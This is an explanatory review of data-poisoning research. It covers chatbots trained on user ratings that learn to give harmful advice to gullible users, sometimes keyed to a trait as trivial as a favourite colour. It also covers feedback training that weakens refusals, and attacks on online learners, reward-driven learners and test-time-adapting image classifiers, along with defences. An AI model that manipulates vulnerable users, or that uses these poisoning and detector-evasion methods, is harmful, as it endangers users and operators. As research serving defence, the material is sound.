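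The researchers then made most of the therapy users non-gameable. Each user had a short profile that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share fell.

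The way the experiment selected conversations may help explain why so few users were enough. Only the top sixteenth (6.25%) became positive examples, so if gameable users gave the highest ratings, 2% of users could supply almost a third of those examples. An operator who trains only on the most enthusiastic feedback could give a poisoner the same advantage.

The model learned to target gameable users even when it wasn't told who was gullible. In one version, half the users were gameable and the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour. The model learned to give harmful advice to users who liked red but not to those who liked blue. It learned this faster than it had with the profiles about gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" made it more careful. In another version, nothing distinguished the users at the start, so the model had to judge them from the conversation.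 It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

A liking for red acts here as a backdoor trigger, although nobody planted the backdoor. Williams and colleagues suggest that users could also create one deliberately, by using their ratings to train a model to behave harmfully only towards people with a particular profile.

Standard tests mostly missed the change. With 2% of users gameable, the therapy model scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data raised some models' scores on these benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

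Filtering worked better, but unevenly. The researchers had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but training on the borderline ones that remained still made the chatbot harmful.

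### Later experiments

In a follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found that these results depend on the model, the setting and the training method. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of the therapy, advice and political settings. Half the users were gameable, and they measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others.

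In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users less. The rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84 (−1 would mean that exploitation always falls as size rises). In the advice and political settings, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. Further tests traced the difference between the therapy and advice settings to two features of larger models. They became more cautious when their instructions cast them as therapists, but they were also better at spotting, from a user's writing style, who wanted approval.

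The training method in this follow-up compares several answers to the same prompt, so it mainly reinforces behaviour the model already produces fairly often. Safety training therefore gives some protection by making harmful answers rare. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as exploitative in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models. The earlier method, which picks the best-rated conversations from a large pool, is more likely to reinforce a rare harmful answer.

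Eshuijs and colleagues also checked whether seven existing safety benchmarks could predict which models would go wrong. Only a sycophancy benchmark was useful, and it worked well in the advice setting but not in the therapy setting. Sycophancy tests like those OpenAI promised would therefore catch only some of these failures.

A model may learn bad behaviour even when ratings don't reward it. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained the open model Qwen3 14B on simulated users' comments, using a hindsight method like the one in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. They used 20 harmful requests, all of which the original model refused or answered safely. They told the simulated users to accept refusals and be positive, and at first these users praised the model for refusing.

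The model nevertheless became more willing to help with harmful requests it had not seen in training. It complied with 31% of them before training and 55% at the stage of training when it was most harmful. The peak was 64% in a variant where the user's comment was a general recommendation attached to the request. Training on randomly generated harmless requests alone did not have this effect, but mixing them with the harmful ones did not prevent it. A filter for malicious feedback would not have prevented it either, because none of the feedback was malicious.

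## Learners that update after every example: what theory says an attacker can do

OpenAI could give only an early assessment of how far users' ratings had changed GPT-4o. For much simpler models, researchers can calculate how far a given amount of poison will move the weights, and sometimes prove that an attack cannot succeed. Many of these results concern online learning, in which a model updates after each example as it arrives. The usual rule is

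$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t, z_t).$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the current weights, $z_t$ for the new example, and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on that example. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the update moves the weights in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on the step size $\eta_t$. Because the gradient depends on the current weights, the same example can have a different effect an hour later, and the examples that follow it can undo that effect. An attacker therefore has to decide both when to send poison and how much to send.

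### A running average under attack

A running average is about the simplest learner of this kind. Suppose it gives each new value $x_t$ a weight of 0.01:

$$m_{t+1} = m_t - 0.01\,(m_t - x_t).$$

This is the rule above with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(m-x)^2$. Suppose also that honest values average 0 and the attacker sends values of 10. If one value in every hundred is poisoned, the running average settles at about 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. If the attacker instead sends a hundred poisoned values in a row, the average moves from 0 to 10 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 6.3, which is 63% of the way to 10. It then takes about 410 honest values to bring the average back down to 0.1.

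Both attacks poison 100 of the 10,000 values in the stream, or 1%. The best time for the burst depends on whether the attacker wants to ruin the final model or do damage throughout the stream. A burst at the very end leaves the final average wrong by 6.3, but the average error over the whole stream is only 0.04. A burst at the start has almost no effect on the final average, but the average error over the stream is 0.1, about the same as for evenly spaced poison.

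*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives limits on poisoning for a related learner, a detector that flags any input too far from a centre it keeps updating.

### Choosing when to poison

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies both aims. The attacker knows the whole stream in advance, including its order, and can rewrite a fixed number of examples. The learner is a linear classifier that starts with accuracy above 90% and clips each input so that the attacker can't simply send enormous numbers. The experiments used streams of 400 examples from four datasets, including handwritten digits and spam.

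When the step size was constant or shrank slowly, attacks on the final model mostly changed examples near the end of the stream. Attacks on performance throughout the stream started early, and on some datasets they were spread along it. This matches what happens with the running average. When the step size shrank quickly, in proportion to $1/t$, both kinds of attack concentrated on the start because later examples hardly moved the model. These learners were also the most vulnerable, probably because they depend so heavily on a few early examples.

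Except on one simple synthetic dataset, attackers who exploited the order of the examples did better than those who ignored it or just flipped labels. The paper shows the accuracy losses only as curves. Some of the attacks were large. In the tests that recorded which positions in the sequence one of the attacks changed, the attacker could alter between 40 and 160 of the 400 examples, a far greater share than most users of a popular service could supply. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest, but did not test, a defence that uses the average of the weights over the second half of training, so that no short run of examples has too much influence.

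Real attackers don't know what data will arrive next, but *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) showed that they may do almost as well as if they did. The attacker in the paper sees the model's current weights and each new example, and can alter the example before the model learns from it. Each step carries a penalty that combines the size of the alteration with the model's distance from the attacker's target, and minimizing the total penalty is a control problem. At each step, the attacker uses past data to predict future examples, plans a sequence of alterations, and makes only the first before planning again.

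In a small test, the model tracked the centres of two clusters of numbers, at −1 and +1. It started with estimates of −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to push these out to −3 and +3. With no attack, the attacker's total loss over 500 steps, with later steps counting for less, was 3,643. An attacker who minimised the loss of each step separately reduced this to only 3,372. One who planned ahead reached 1,265, almost as good as the 1,256 of an attacker who knew all the future data. The planning attacker made large changes early on to move the centres outwards, accepting a higher loss at first, and then smaller changes to hold them there.

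On ten real datasets, the step-by-step attacker did little better than no attack. The planner matched the all-knowing attacker on the seven datasets where it had enough computing time to look 80 steps ahead. Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an attacker loses by having to guess the data distribution, but with the discount they used, the limit is too loose to be useful unless the error in the guess is below about 0.01. Their attacker could alter every example, so the experiments show that planning helps but not what an attacker could do by poisoning only a small share of the examples.

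### Four filters, and when they work

An operator can filter out suspicious examples before training. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) worked out when four such filters stop an attacker trying to move a linear classifier to chosen target weights. They assumed that the attacker knows the filter's rules. For the two filters that use class centres, they also assumed that the operator calculates the centres from clean data the attacker can't alter.

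| Defence | Poisoning is rapid if | Poisoning is impossible if |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit: reject inputs with very large values | Always | Never |
| Trusted labels: the attacker supplies the input and somebody else labels it | Small, correctly labelled examples can push straight towards the target | No mixture of correctly labelled examples pushes straight towards the target |
| Distance to centre: reject inputs far from the centre of their class | The permitted distance is large enough to include an input of all zeros | The permitted distance is small and both classes push away from the target |
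| Slab: the same, but measure distance only along the line between the two class centres | The permitted band for either class includes an input of all zeros | Neither band includes it, and the target requires a push against the direction that separates the classes |

The all-zeros input matters because each example pushes this classifier's weights along the line from zero to that example's input. If a filter accepts small inputs in every direction around zero, the attacker can push the weights in any direction. "Rapid" means that the number of poisoned examples grows only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants, so halving the remaining distance to the target takes roughly the same number of extra examples each time. In the spam filter experiments, poisoning succeeded despite trusted labels, since the victim labelled the attacker's mail correctly.

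Wang and colleagues tested the three filters other than trusted labels on four datasets, adding 80 to 200 poisoned examples at the end of the stream. The length limit was the weakest. The slab filter was the strongest and could block the attack while still accepting 70% to 80% of clean examples.

A more realistic attacker does not know the future, cannot choose when to send poison, and wants the model to make mistakes throughout. With this attacker, the difficulty of the learning task becomes important, as two artificial examples show. In both, the operator's only defense is the length limit, and the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

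In the easy task, each input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. Every clean example contains everything the model needs to learn, so the model recovers quickly from poison, and the attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10% of clean examples. In the hard task, inputs have 10,000 dimensions and each clean example carries information about only one of them, so it corrects a single weight, while a poisoned example can change all 10,000 at once. The attacker can, with probability above 99%, cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

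Results on real data followed the same pattern when 10% of the stream was poisoned. Errors were lowest on a breast cancer dataset with nine features, where the two classes are easy to separate. They were highest on film reviews, where the attacker could cause more errors than there were poisoned examples. Strict filters did not always help, because they also removed clean data and slowed learning. The best filter settings mostly kept 70% or 90% of the stream.

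### Poisoning a network monitor over several weeks

Clean reference data goes out of date, so many systems retrain on whatever has arrived recently. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked one such system, a detector that monitors an internet provider's network for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic.

The detector measures the traffic on each link every five minutes. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, to learn the few patterns that account for most normal variation. It raises an alarm when a new measurement is too far from those patterns. In earlier uses, operators retrained it regularly, for example every week, and Rubinstein and colleagues assumed weekly retraining with any detected anomalies removed from the data.

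Before launching a flood, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route. The chaff makes traffic on the route more variable, so PCA learns to treat large swings there as normal. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) measured the effect on data from Abilene, an American research network. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of simulated floods. A week of chaff that raised traffic on the route by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% rise in traffic increased it to 24%. The attacker needed to know only how much traffic was entering the network at one point.

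An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, did better. In the 2009 experiments, 10% extra traffic raised the miss rate to 38%, and about 30% extra raised it to 90%. Rubinstein and colleagues thought so much extra traffic would probably be noticed.

An attacker can avoid the sudden jump by starting with a little chaff and adding more each week. Any chaff that escapes detection goes into the next week's training data, and the retrained detector then tolerates a larger amount. In the 2008 study, raising traffic by 5% a week for three weeks gave a flood a 50% chance of going undetected. In the later study, slow poisoning could raise the miss rate as high as the one-week attacks did, with far less chaff.

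The 2009 tests of slow poisoning used simulated traffic that was stable from week to week. Real traffic on Abilene changed so much that the detector did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. The researchers reasonably argue that stable traffic should be the easy case for the defender, but the size of the effect on a real network is uncertain.

PCA finds directions with high variance, and because variance squares each deviation, a few extreme measurements can dominate it. The replacement detector, also called ANTIDOTE, instead finds directions in which the median distance from the median is large. It also sets the alarm threshold with medians, and allows for large deviations being more common than in a normal distribution. In one demonstration with 35% of the data poisoned, PCA's main direction swung towards the attacker's route, while ANTIDOTE's moved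 noticeably less. With moderate amounts of chaff, the original detector came close to guessing at random, but ANTIDOTE still worked well. It lost very little accuracy when there was no attack.

Slow poisoning doesn't always work, even against detectors without this protection. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested it on autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal signals and raise an alarm when the reproduction is poor. The attacker fed the network a series of signals that changed gradually from a normal one to the attack. This worked for small attacks. For larger ones, the poison always triggered an alarm, either on the poisoned signals or on a clean signal kept for checking. No significant attack succeeded when it distorted a different part of the signal.

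### Learners that see only rewards

In reinforcement learning, the attacker can corrupt the reward instead of the example. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this for Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-run reward for each action in each situation, or state. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. The attacker can raise or lower each reward by up to $\Delta$, and wants the learner to give particular actions the highest estimate in certain states.

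An attacker can change rewards by a fixed rule, or read the learner's table and adapt. An attacker who uses a fixed rule may have to wait for the learner to reach the right states by chance. In one set of experiments, a learner with two available actions chose the less preferred one 5% of the time. The probability of four such choices in a row is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of choices needed grows. An adaptive attacker can reward each move towards the state it wants to change, alter the learner's preference there, and then lead the learner to the next state.

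Zhang and colleagues proved that the number of steps the adaptive attack takes grows only polynomially with the number of states, if $\Delta$ is large and the attacker wants to change few states. Their upper limit for the fixed rule grows exponentially, but an upper limit alone does not show that every fixed rule is slow. When they used reinforcement learning to search for better fixed rules, however, the best ones still took exponentially longer as they added states.

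Their main numerical example exaggerates the advantage of the adaptive attack over the fixed rule because the two had different values of $\Delta$. In a corridor of five states, the fixed rule took 9,430 steps with a $\Delta$ of 0.2, and the adaptive attack took 30.4 with a $\Delta$ of 1. At a $\Delta$ of 0.1, the best adaptive attacks were no faster than the best fixed rules. Reacting to the learner helps only if the attacker can change rewards by enough to steer it.

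If $\Delta$ is small enough, the attack fails completely. Changing every reward by $\Delta$ can change a long-run estimate by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. The learner therefore ends up with the correct choices if

$$\Delta < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2},$$

where $g$ is the smallest gap in any state between the value of the best action and the next best. In the corridor this safe limit was only 0.0069, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. An operator can raise it by designing rewards that separate good actions clearly from bad ones. The guarantee also requires the learner to try every action in every state again and again, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate.

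*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test of attackability for a broader class of problems, where rewards and the chances of moving between states are linear functions of known features. The paper calls a problem attackable if the attacker can make the learner follow a target policy almost all the time while the total change to rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

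The test searches for a set of false rewards, within a size limit, that leaves the target actions' rewards unchanged but makes each target action better than its alternatives by a margin $\epsilon$. The problem is attackable exactly when the largest possible $\epsilon$ is positive. The attacker then has to alter rewards only when the learner departs from the target, which a competent learner does less and less often.

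Sometimes no such rewards exist. Suppose there is only one decision to make, and the target action's features are exactly halfway between those of two other actions. Its reward must then be the average of theirs, so it cannot be higher than both, whatever the attacker does. This protection comes from the problem, so even a learner with no defences has it.

To try the test on more realistic tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues built linear approximations of three simulated control problems, such as making a two-legged robot run. The test was right in 97% to 100% of cases where it predicted that an attack would work, and in 88% to 95% of cases where it predicted that an attack would fail. These results don't guarantee the same accuracy on the original tasks, which are not linear.

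### Assumptions that fail for language models

Most of the attackers in these papers can do much more than a language model's users. They know the learner's weights and often alter other people's data or every reward it receives.

Timing probably also matters less when a company trains on large batches. The company can collect a few hours of traffic and shuffle it, so a hundred poisoned messages sent together would be scattered among the others rather than processed in a row, as they are in the running average. An attacker could still choose which training cycle to target.

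The proofs of safety transfer to language models no better than the attacks do. The proofs rely on linear models, or on a set of states small enough for the learner to visit each one repeatedly, whereas a language model is a nonlinear network with billions of weights and may never receive the same prompt twice. They also usually assume that the distribution of honest data stays the same, but real users change what they ask, partly in response to the model's own answers.

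The results on filters are also limited because they define an attack's success as reaching particular target weights or causing many errors overall. Many different settings of a language model's weights could produce the same false claim about a company, so keeping an attacker from reaching one of them would not prevent the claim. The model could also learn the claim without making more mistakes on anything else.

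## Image classifiers that adapt to the batch they are given

Image classifiers trained on clear photographs make many more mistakes on noisy or blurred ones, so some classifiers adapt to every batch of images they receive. Vision researchers call this test-time adaptation. Attacks on these classifiers show how far the theory of online poisoning applies to neural networks with millions of weights.

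The operator has no correct labels for the new images, so the model has to adapt using only the images. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a classifier on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with noise, blur and other corruption added. Even a simple form of adaptation reduced the share of images it mislabelled from 44% to 20%.

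### How one image affects another

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature $z$, an internal number such as the strength of an edge or a texture:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}} + \beta.$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An ordinary classifier takes the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ from its training data. The simplest adaptation method uses the mean and variance of the current batch instead. If fog lowers the contrast of every image, this rescaling partly corrects for it.

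Other methods also change the weights. A popular one, TENT, takes a gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty and is close to zero when the model is confident of one class. Other methods train on pseudo-labels. Unlike the new statistics, which last for only one batch, the new weights usually carry over to later batches.

The batch statistics allow one user's images to affect how the network processes another's. For example, a batch of 200 images might contain 190 honest images, whose values for some feature follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ten images from an attacker, all with a value of 10. The attacker's images raise the batch mean to 10 × 10/200 = 0.5 and the standard deviation to about 2.4. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, an honest image with a value of 0.4 now gets (0.4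 − 0.5)/2.4, or about −0.04. Many networks then set negative values to zero, which removes the feature from an image that nobody altered.

If the attacker's ten values were each 20, the mean would move twice as far, but the median would still rise from 0 to about 0.07. However large the ten values are, they move the middle of the batch from between the 95th and 96th honest values to between the 100th and 101st.

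### An attacker who can see the whole batch

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) turned this weakness into an attack in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. The attacker picks a benign image in the batch and a wrong label for it, then repeatedly adjusts the pixels of the malicious images. Each adjustment uses the gradient to find changes that would shift the batch's statistics so that the prediction for the target image moves towards the wrong label.

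The experiments tested six adaptation methods on batches of 200 images. On ImageNet-C, which has corrupted photographs in 1,000 classes, ten malicious images (5% of the batch) gave the target the attacker's chosen label in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials, depending on the method. Five images succeeded in 58% to 81% of trials. CIFAR-10-C was much harder to attack. Ten images succeeded in 23% to 26% of trials, and the attacker needed 40 to reach 83% to 93%.

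An attack this strong can also change the other predictions in the batch, which might reveal it. Wu and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing those predictions. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time, while accuracy on the other honest images fell by only about two percentage points.

The attacker had to know the model's current weights and see every other image in the batch, including the target. Wu and colleagues suggest that a malicious insider might have this access. The attacker did not need the training data or, in most experiments, need to know which adaptation method the model used. In the main tests, the attacker could set pixels to any value. When the changes had to be almost invisible, the attacker needed 32 malicious images for near-certain success on ImageNet-C.

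A version of the attack that tried to spoil every prediction in the batch also needed the correct labels of the benign images, which even an insider would not have. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, 2025) compares the attack with and without those labels. With 40 malicious images in a batch of 200, the attack raised the error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 20% to 34% with correct labels, but only to 21% with the model's own predictions as labels.

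They then designed an attack that doesn't need labels, though the attacker still has to see the honest images. It pushes the features of those images away from the centre of their predicted class and towards the average of the whole batch, where classes are hard to tell apart. The attack raised the error rate to 39%.

These attacks depend more on the fraction of the batch that is poisoned than on the number of poisoned images. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports that when 20% of the batch was malicious, targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C succeeded 84% to 88% of the time at every batch size from 16 to 200. An attacker who sends very little of a service's total traffic could therefore still control enough of one batch, but the poisoned images would have to arrive in the same batch as the target.

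### An attacker with only a user's view

Su and colleagues argued that such assumptions exaggerate the danger. Their attacker knows the model's initial weights, which is realistic when an operator starts from a public model, but can't see the current weights or other users' images. Every query counts towards the attacker's budget, and the attack has to happen while other people are using the service.

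The attacker keeps a private copy of the initial model, trains it to match the live model's answers to the attacker's own queries, and uses it to design malicious images. Some of these images make the model uncertain while ruling out the correct class, and others make it confident in a wrong class. The attacker also keeps the images' internal features close to those of ordinary images, so that what the model learns from them also affects its predictions for honest users.

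With the private copy, the strongest attack on TENT produced a 74% error rate on CIFAR-10-C, the same as when the attacker could read the live weights. Hiding the current weights therefore gives little protection if the initial ones are public.

The table shows the error rates Su and colleagues measured on benign images, with no attack and under the most damaging of the attacks they tried (seven on CIFAR-10-C, five on ImageNet-C). The malicious images arrived in separate batches spread evenly through the stream, so they could affect the results on benign images only through lasting changes to the model.

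| Method | How it adapts | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, worst attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps the original model | 44% | 44% | 82% | 82% |
| TENT | Makes every prediction more confident | 20% | 74% | 63% | 78% |
| RPL | Trains on pseudo-labels, allowing for some wrong ones | 21% | 72% | Not tested | Not tested |
| EATA | Skips uncertain images and limits drift from the original weights | 18% | 45% | Not tested | Not tested |
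| TTAC | Matches features to those of the training data | 17% | 34% | Not tested | Not tested |
| SAR | Skips uncertain images and seeks weights that tolerate small changes | 19% | 27% | 61% | 73% |
| CoTTA | Averages weights over time, trains on altered copies of images and resets some weights | 16% | 18% | 63% | 69% |
| ROID | Keeps mixing in the original weights and gives some images more influence than others | 16% | 19% | 53% | 60% |

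Under attack, TENT made more errors than the original, unadapted model on CIFAR-10-C but fewer on ImageNet-C, so turning adaptation off is not always safer.

In these tests, half the images in the stream were malicious, which is an unrealistically high share. The attacker could also change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the limit in Wu and colleagues' nearly invisible attack. It is therefore reassuring that CoTTA and ROID held up well. Sending the malicious images in a burst instead of spreading them out made little difference. With the strongest attack on CIFAR-10-C, the average error rate across methods was 36.8% for the burst and 36.3% when the images were spread out.

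To find out which design choices helped, Su and colleagues added them one at a time to a method like TENT. The basic method had error rates of 54% and 74% under their two attacks on CIFAR-10-C. Ignoring images with uncertain predictions lowered these to 46% and 36%. Training the model to give the same answer for altered copies of an image, such as flipped or recoloured ones, then lowered them to 24% and 20%. Finally, adding a moving average of the weights, which changes slowly and guides the training of the live model, reduced both error rates to about 20%, the same as with no attack. Randomly restoring some original weights helped on its own but not when combined with the other measures.

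### Resubmitting the model's mistakes

Training on altered copies can also help an attacker. In *R.I.P*, Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) studied an attacker who knows nothing about the model's weights and doesn't edit any pixels. The attacker needs only a set of labelled images, and keeps resubmitting the images from one class that the model misclassifies. The model uses its wrong answers as pseudo-labels, becomes more confident in them, and may eventually stop predicting the correct class for any image.

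On CIFAR-10-C, this raised ROID's error rate from 28% to 37% and CoTTA's from 31% to 34%. The increases on ImageNet-C were smaller, at most about seven percentage points. The attacker filled every batch for 500 rounds, so the experiment shows that the mechanism works but not that an ordinary user could exploit it on a busy service.

In these experiments, stronger alterations to the images made the attack more damaging, the opposite of what Su and colleagues found. This is probably because their attack depends on precise pixel patterns, which flipping or recolouring an image can break. A naturally misclassified photograph has no such pattern, so each altered copy adds another example with the wrong label. Updating the model more slowly reduced the damage in both studies.

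### Replacing the mean with the median

Wu and colleagues' best defence for an ordinary model combined the batch's statistics with those from training, and used only the training statistics in some of the later layers. With 20 malicious images in a batch of 200 from ImageNet-C, the defence roughly halved the attack's success and reduced accuracy very slightly.

Park and colleagues proposed a simpler change, MedBN, which uses the median of the batch instead of the mean as the centre in each normalisation layer. They proved that one malicious value can move the mean any distance, while the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as these are a majority. Robust aggregation applies the same idea to training updates. MedBN works with existing adaptation methods and needs no retraining.

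Against targeted attacks on a classifier that only recomputes its statistics, the gains were large:

| Dataset | Malicious images in a batch of 200 | Attack success, mean | Attack success, median | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

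Accuracy fell slightly on the two CIFAR datasets and by about three percentage points on ImageNet-C. An operator who rarely faces attacks might not want to accept that loss.

The protection weakens as the malicious share grows. On CIFAR-10-C, attacks on MedBN succeeded 7% of the time with ten malicious images and 38% with 80. This fits the earlier example, where the median moves by 0.07 with ten malicious images, 0.32 with 40 and almost 1 with 80.

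MedBN also leaves the spread unprotected, because it still calculates the variance as a mean of squared distances. In the example with ten malicious values of 10, the standard deviation is still about 2.4, so the honest feature of 0.4 becomes 0.14. It is no longer negative, but it is about two-thirds smaller. Park and colleagues tried using a median for the spread too, which defended strongly but substantially reduced accuracy.

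### Attacks that get past the defences

Rifat and colleagues got around MedBN by designing the malicious images on a copy of the model with ordinary normalisation. The gradient is of little use to an attacker who works directly on MedBN, because a small change to any value other than the median leaves the median unchanged. The copy provides a useful gradient, and MedBN did little to reduce the errors that the resulting images caused.

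Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, used the same approach for a more selective attack, which makes the model mislabel only images that contain a trigger. The trigger could be a small patch that the attacker sticks on a real object for other people to photograph. The attacker knows the initial weights but not the adaptation method, the current weights or anyone else's images. The trigger works only if the attacker's images are in the same batch, so unlike an ordinary backdoor, it does not have to be stored in the weights.

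The attacker cannot see the real batch, so they simulate thousands of batches using their own images. In each one, some images stand in for the victims' images and carry the trigger, some stand in for ordinary users' images, and the rest carry the changes the attacker is trying to improve. The attack succeeded 67% to 97% of the time across three datasets and five adaptation methods, compared with less than 4% without the attack. Unlike earlier attacks, it did not cause a surge in predictions of one class, which an operator might notice.

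Nguyen and Nguyen's attack succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN. Filters that skip uncertain images failed too, because the model was more confident about the malicious images than about ordinary ones. Park and colleagues had already seen this problem with other attacks. When 20% of a batch was malicious, at least 15% of the images that passed such filters were malicious.

CoTTA's moving average of the weights was a better defense, holding the attack's success rate to about 13%. But the rate rose to about 41% when the attacker blurred, cropped or flipped the malicious images, probably because their effects became more consistent and built up in the average. The attacker had not designed the images to defeat CoTTA, so an attack aimed at it might succeed more often.

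*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents a newer defence that combines predictions from several randomly altered copies of each image, giving more weight to the predictions that seem reliable. It made several adaptation methods more robust on three other datasets with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Given what happened to MedBN, it is important to test this defence against an attack designed to defeat it.

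Adapting to each image separately avoids the shared batch. Wu and colleagues note that these methods are immune to their attack but usually less accurate. The protection also depends on keeping the adapted models separate. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes a poisoning attack on federated systems, in which many devices personalise their models and share what they learn.

### Which results apply to language models

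Most language models normalise each token using only that token's own features, so one user's text does not change the statistics applied to another's. Wu and colleagues' main attack and MedBN therefore have no direct equivalent in them, and neither does much of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, to the extent that it works through shared statistics. Attackers also cannot change a word by a tiny amount as they can a pixel, which makes it harder to use gradients to design malicious text.

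Attacks that work through lasting weight changes are more relevant, whether the model updates during use (test-time training) or in a later training run. Su and colleagues' results suggest that an operator can limit the damage by changing the weights slowly and keeping them close to a trusted version. They also suggest that starting from a public model helps the attacker, even if the operator never releases the updated weights.

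Hoang and colleagues' attack seems the most likely to transfer, since it needs no access to weights or gradients and no edited pixels. The equivalent for a language model trained on pseudo-labels is to keep asking questions the model gets wrong. Discarding uncertain answers would not stop this, because a model can be confident and wrong.

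## Majority-vote rewards: how often they are wrong without an attacker

A language model that learns from its own answers can reinforce its mistakes, as the image classifiers did in Hoang and colleagues' experiments. Sampling many answers and treating the most frequent one as correct lowers this risk but doesn't remove it. The damage an attacker could add depends on how often the most frequent answer is already wrong and how many wrong labels training can tolerate.

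### Learning from the most frequent answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, the method that most later work on majority-vote rewards starts from. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, with enough randomness that they differ. A program extracts the final result from each, such as a number, and the most frequent result becomes the pseudo-label. Training uses 32 of the 64 samples, or rollouts. Those that match the pseudo-label get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, and the update makes answers with above-average reward more likely. The updated model votes again the next time the question comes up, so the pseudo-label can change during training.

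Zuo and colleagues trained each model on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. On MATH-500, training with the true answers worked little better. On AMC, another set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model finished with an average accuracy more than 20 points above that of the initial majority votes it used as pseudo-labels.

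These benchmarks are easy for today's leading models, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The failures are still informative because they occurred where the model had the least knowledge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. A Mistral model that could solve almost none of the AIME problems did no better after training. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest.

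### Wrong labels that give mostly correct rewards

The majority answer is often wrong on hard questions. It was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions in the experiments of *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards.

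Zuo and colleagues found that training on AIME helped even though only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct at the start. At that point, 92% of the rewards were correct. The correct reward for a wrong answer is 0, and a wrong answer gets 0 whenever it differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. Most of the model's wrong answers did differ from the pseudo-label because they were so varied. Its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the total on average.

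The 92% figure makes the rewards look better than they are. Suppose that 10 of 64 answers agree on the same wrong number, 6 are correct, and the other 48 are all different and wrong. The 48 correctly get no reward, so 75% of the rewards are right. But training makes only the 10 matching wrong answers more likely, and it makes the 6 correct ones less likely. The overall improvement probably comes from questions with correct pseudo-labels and from skills that carry over from those questions to others.

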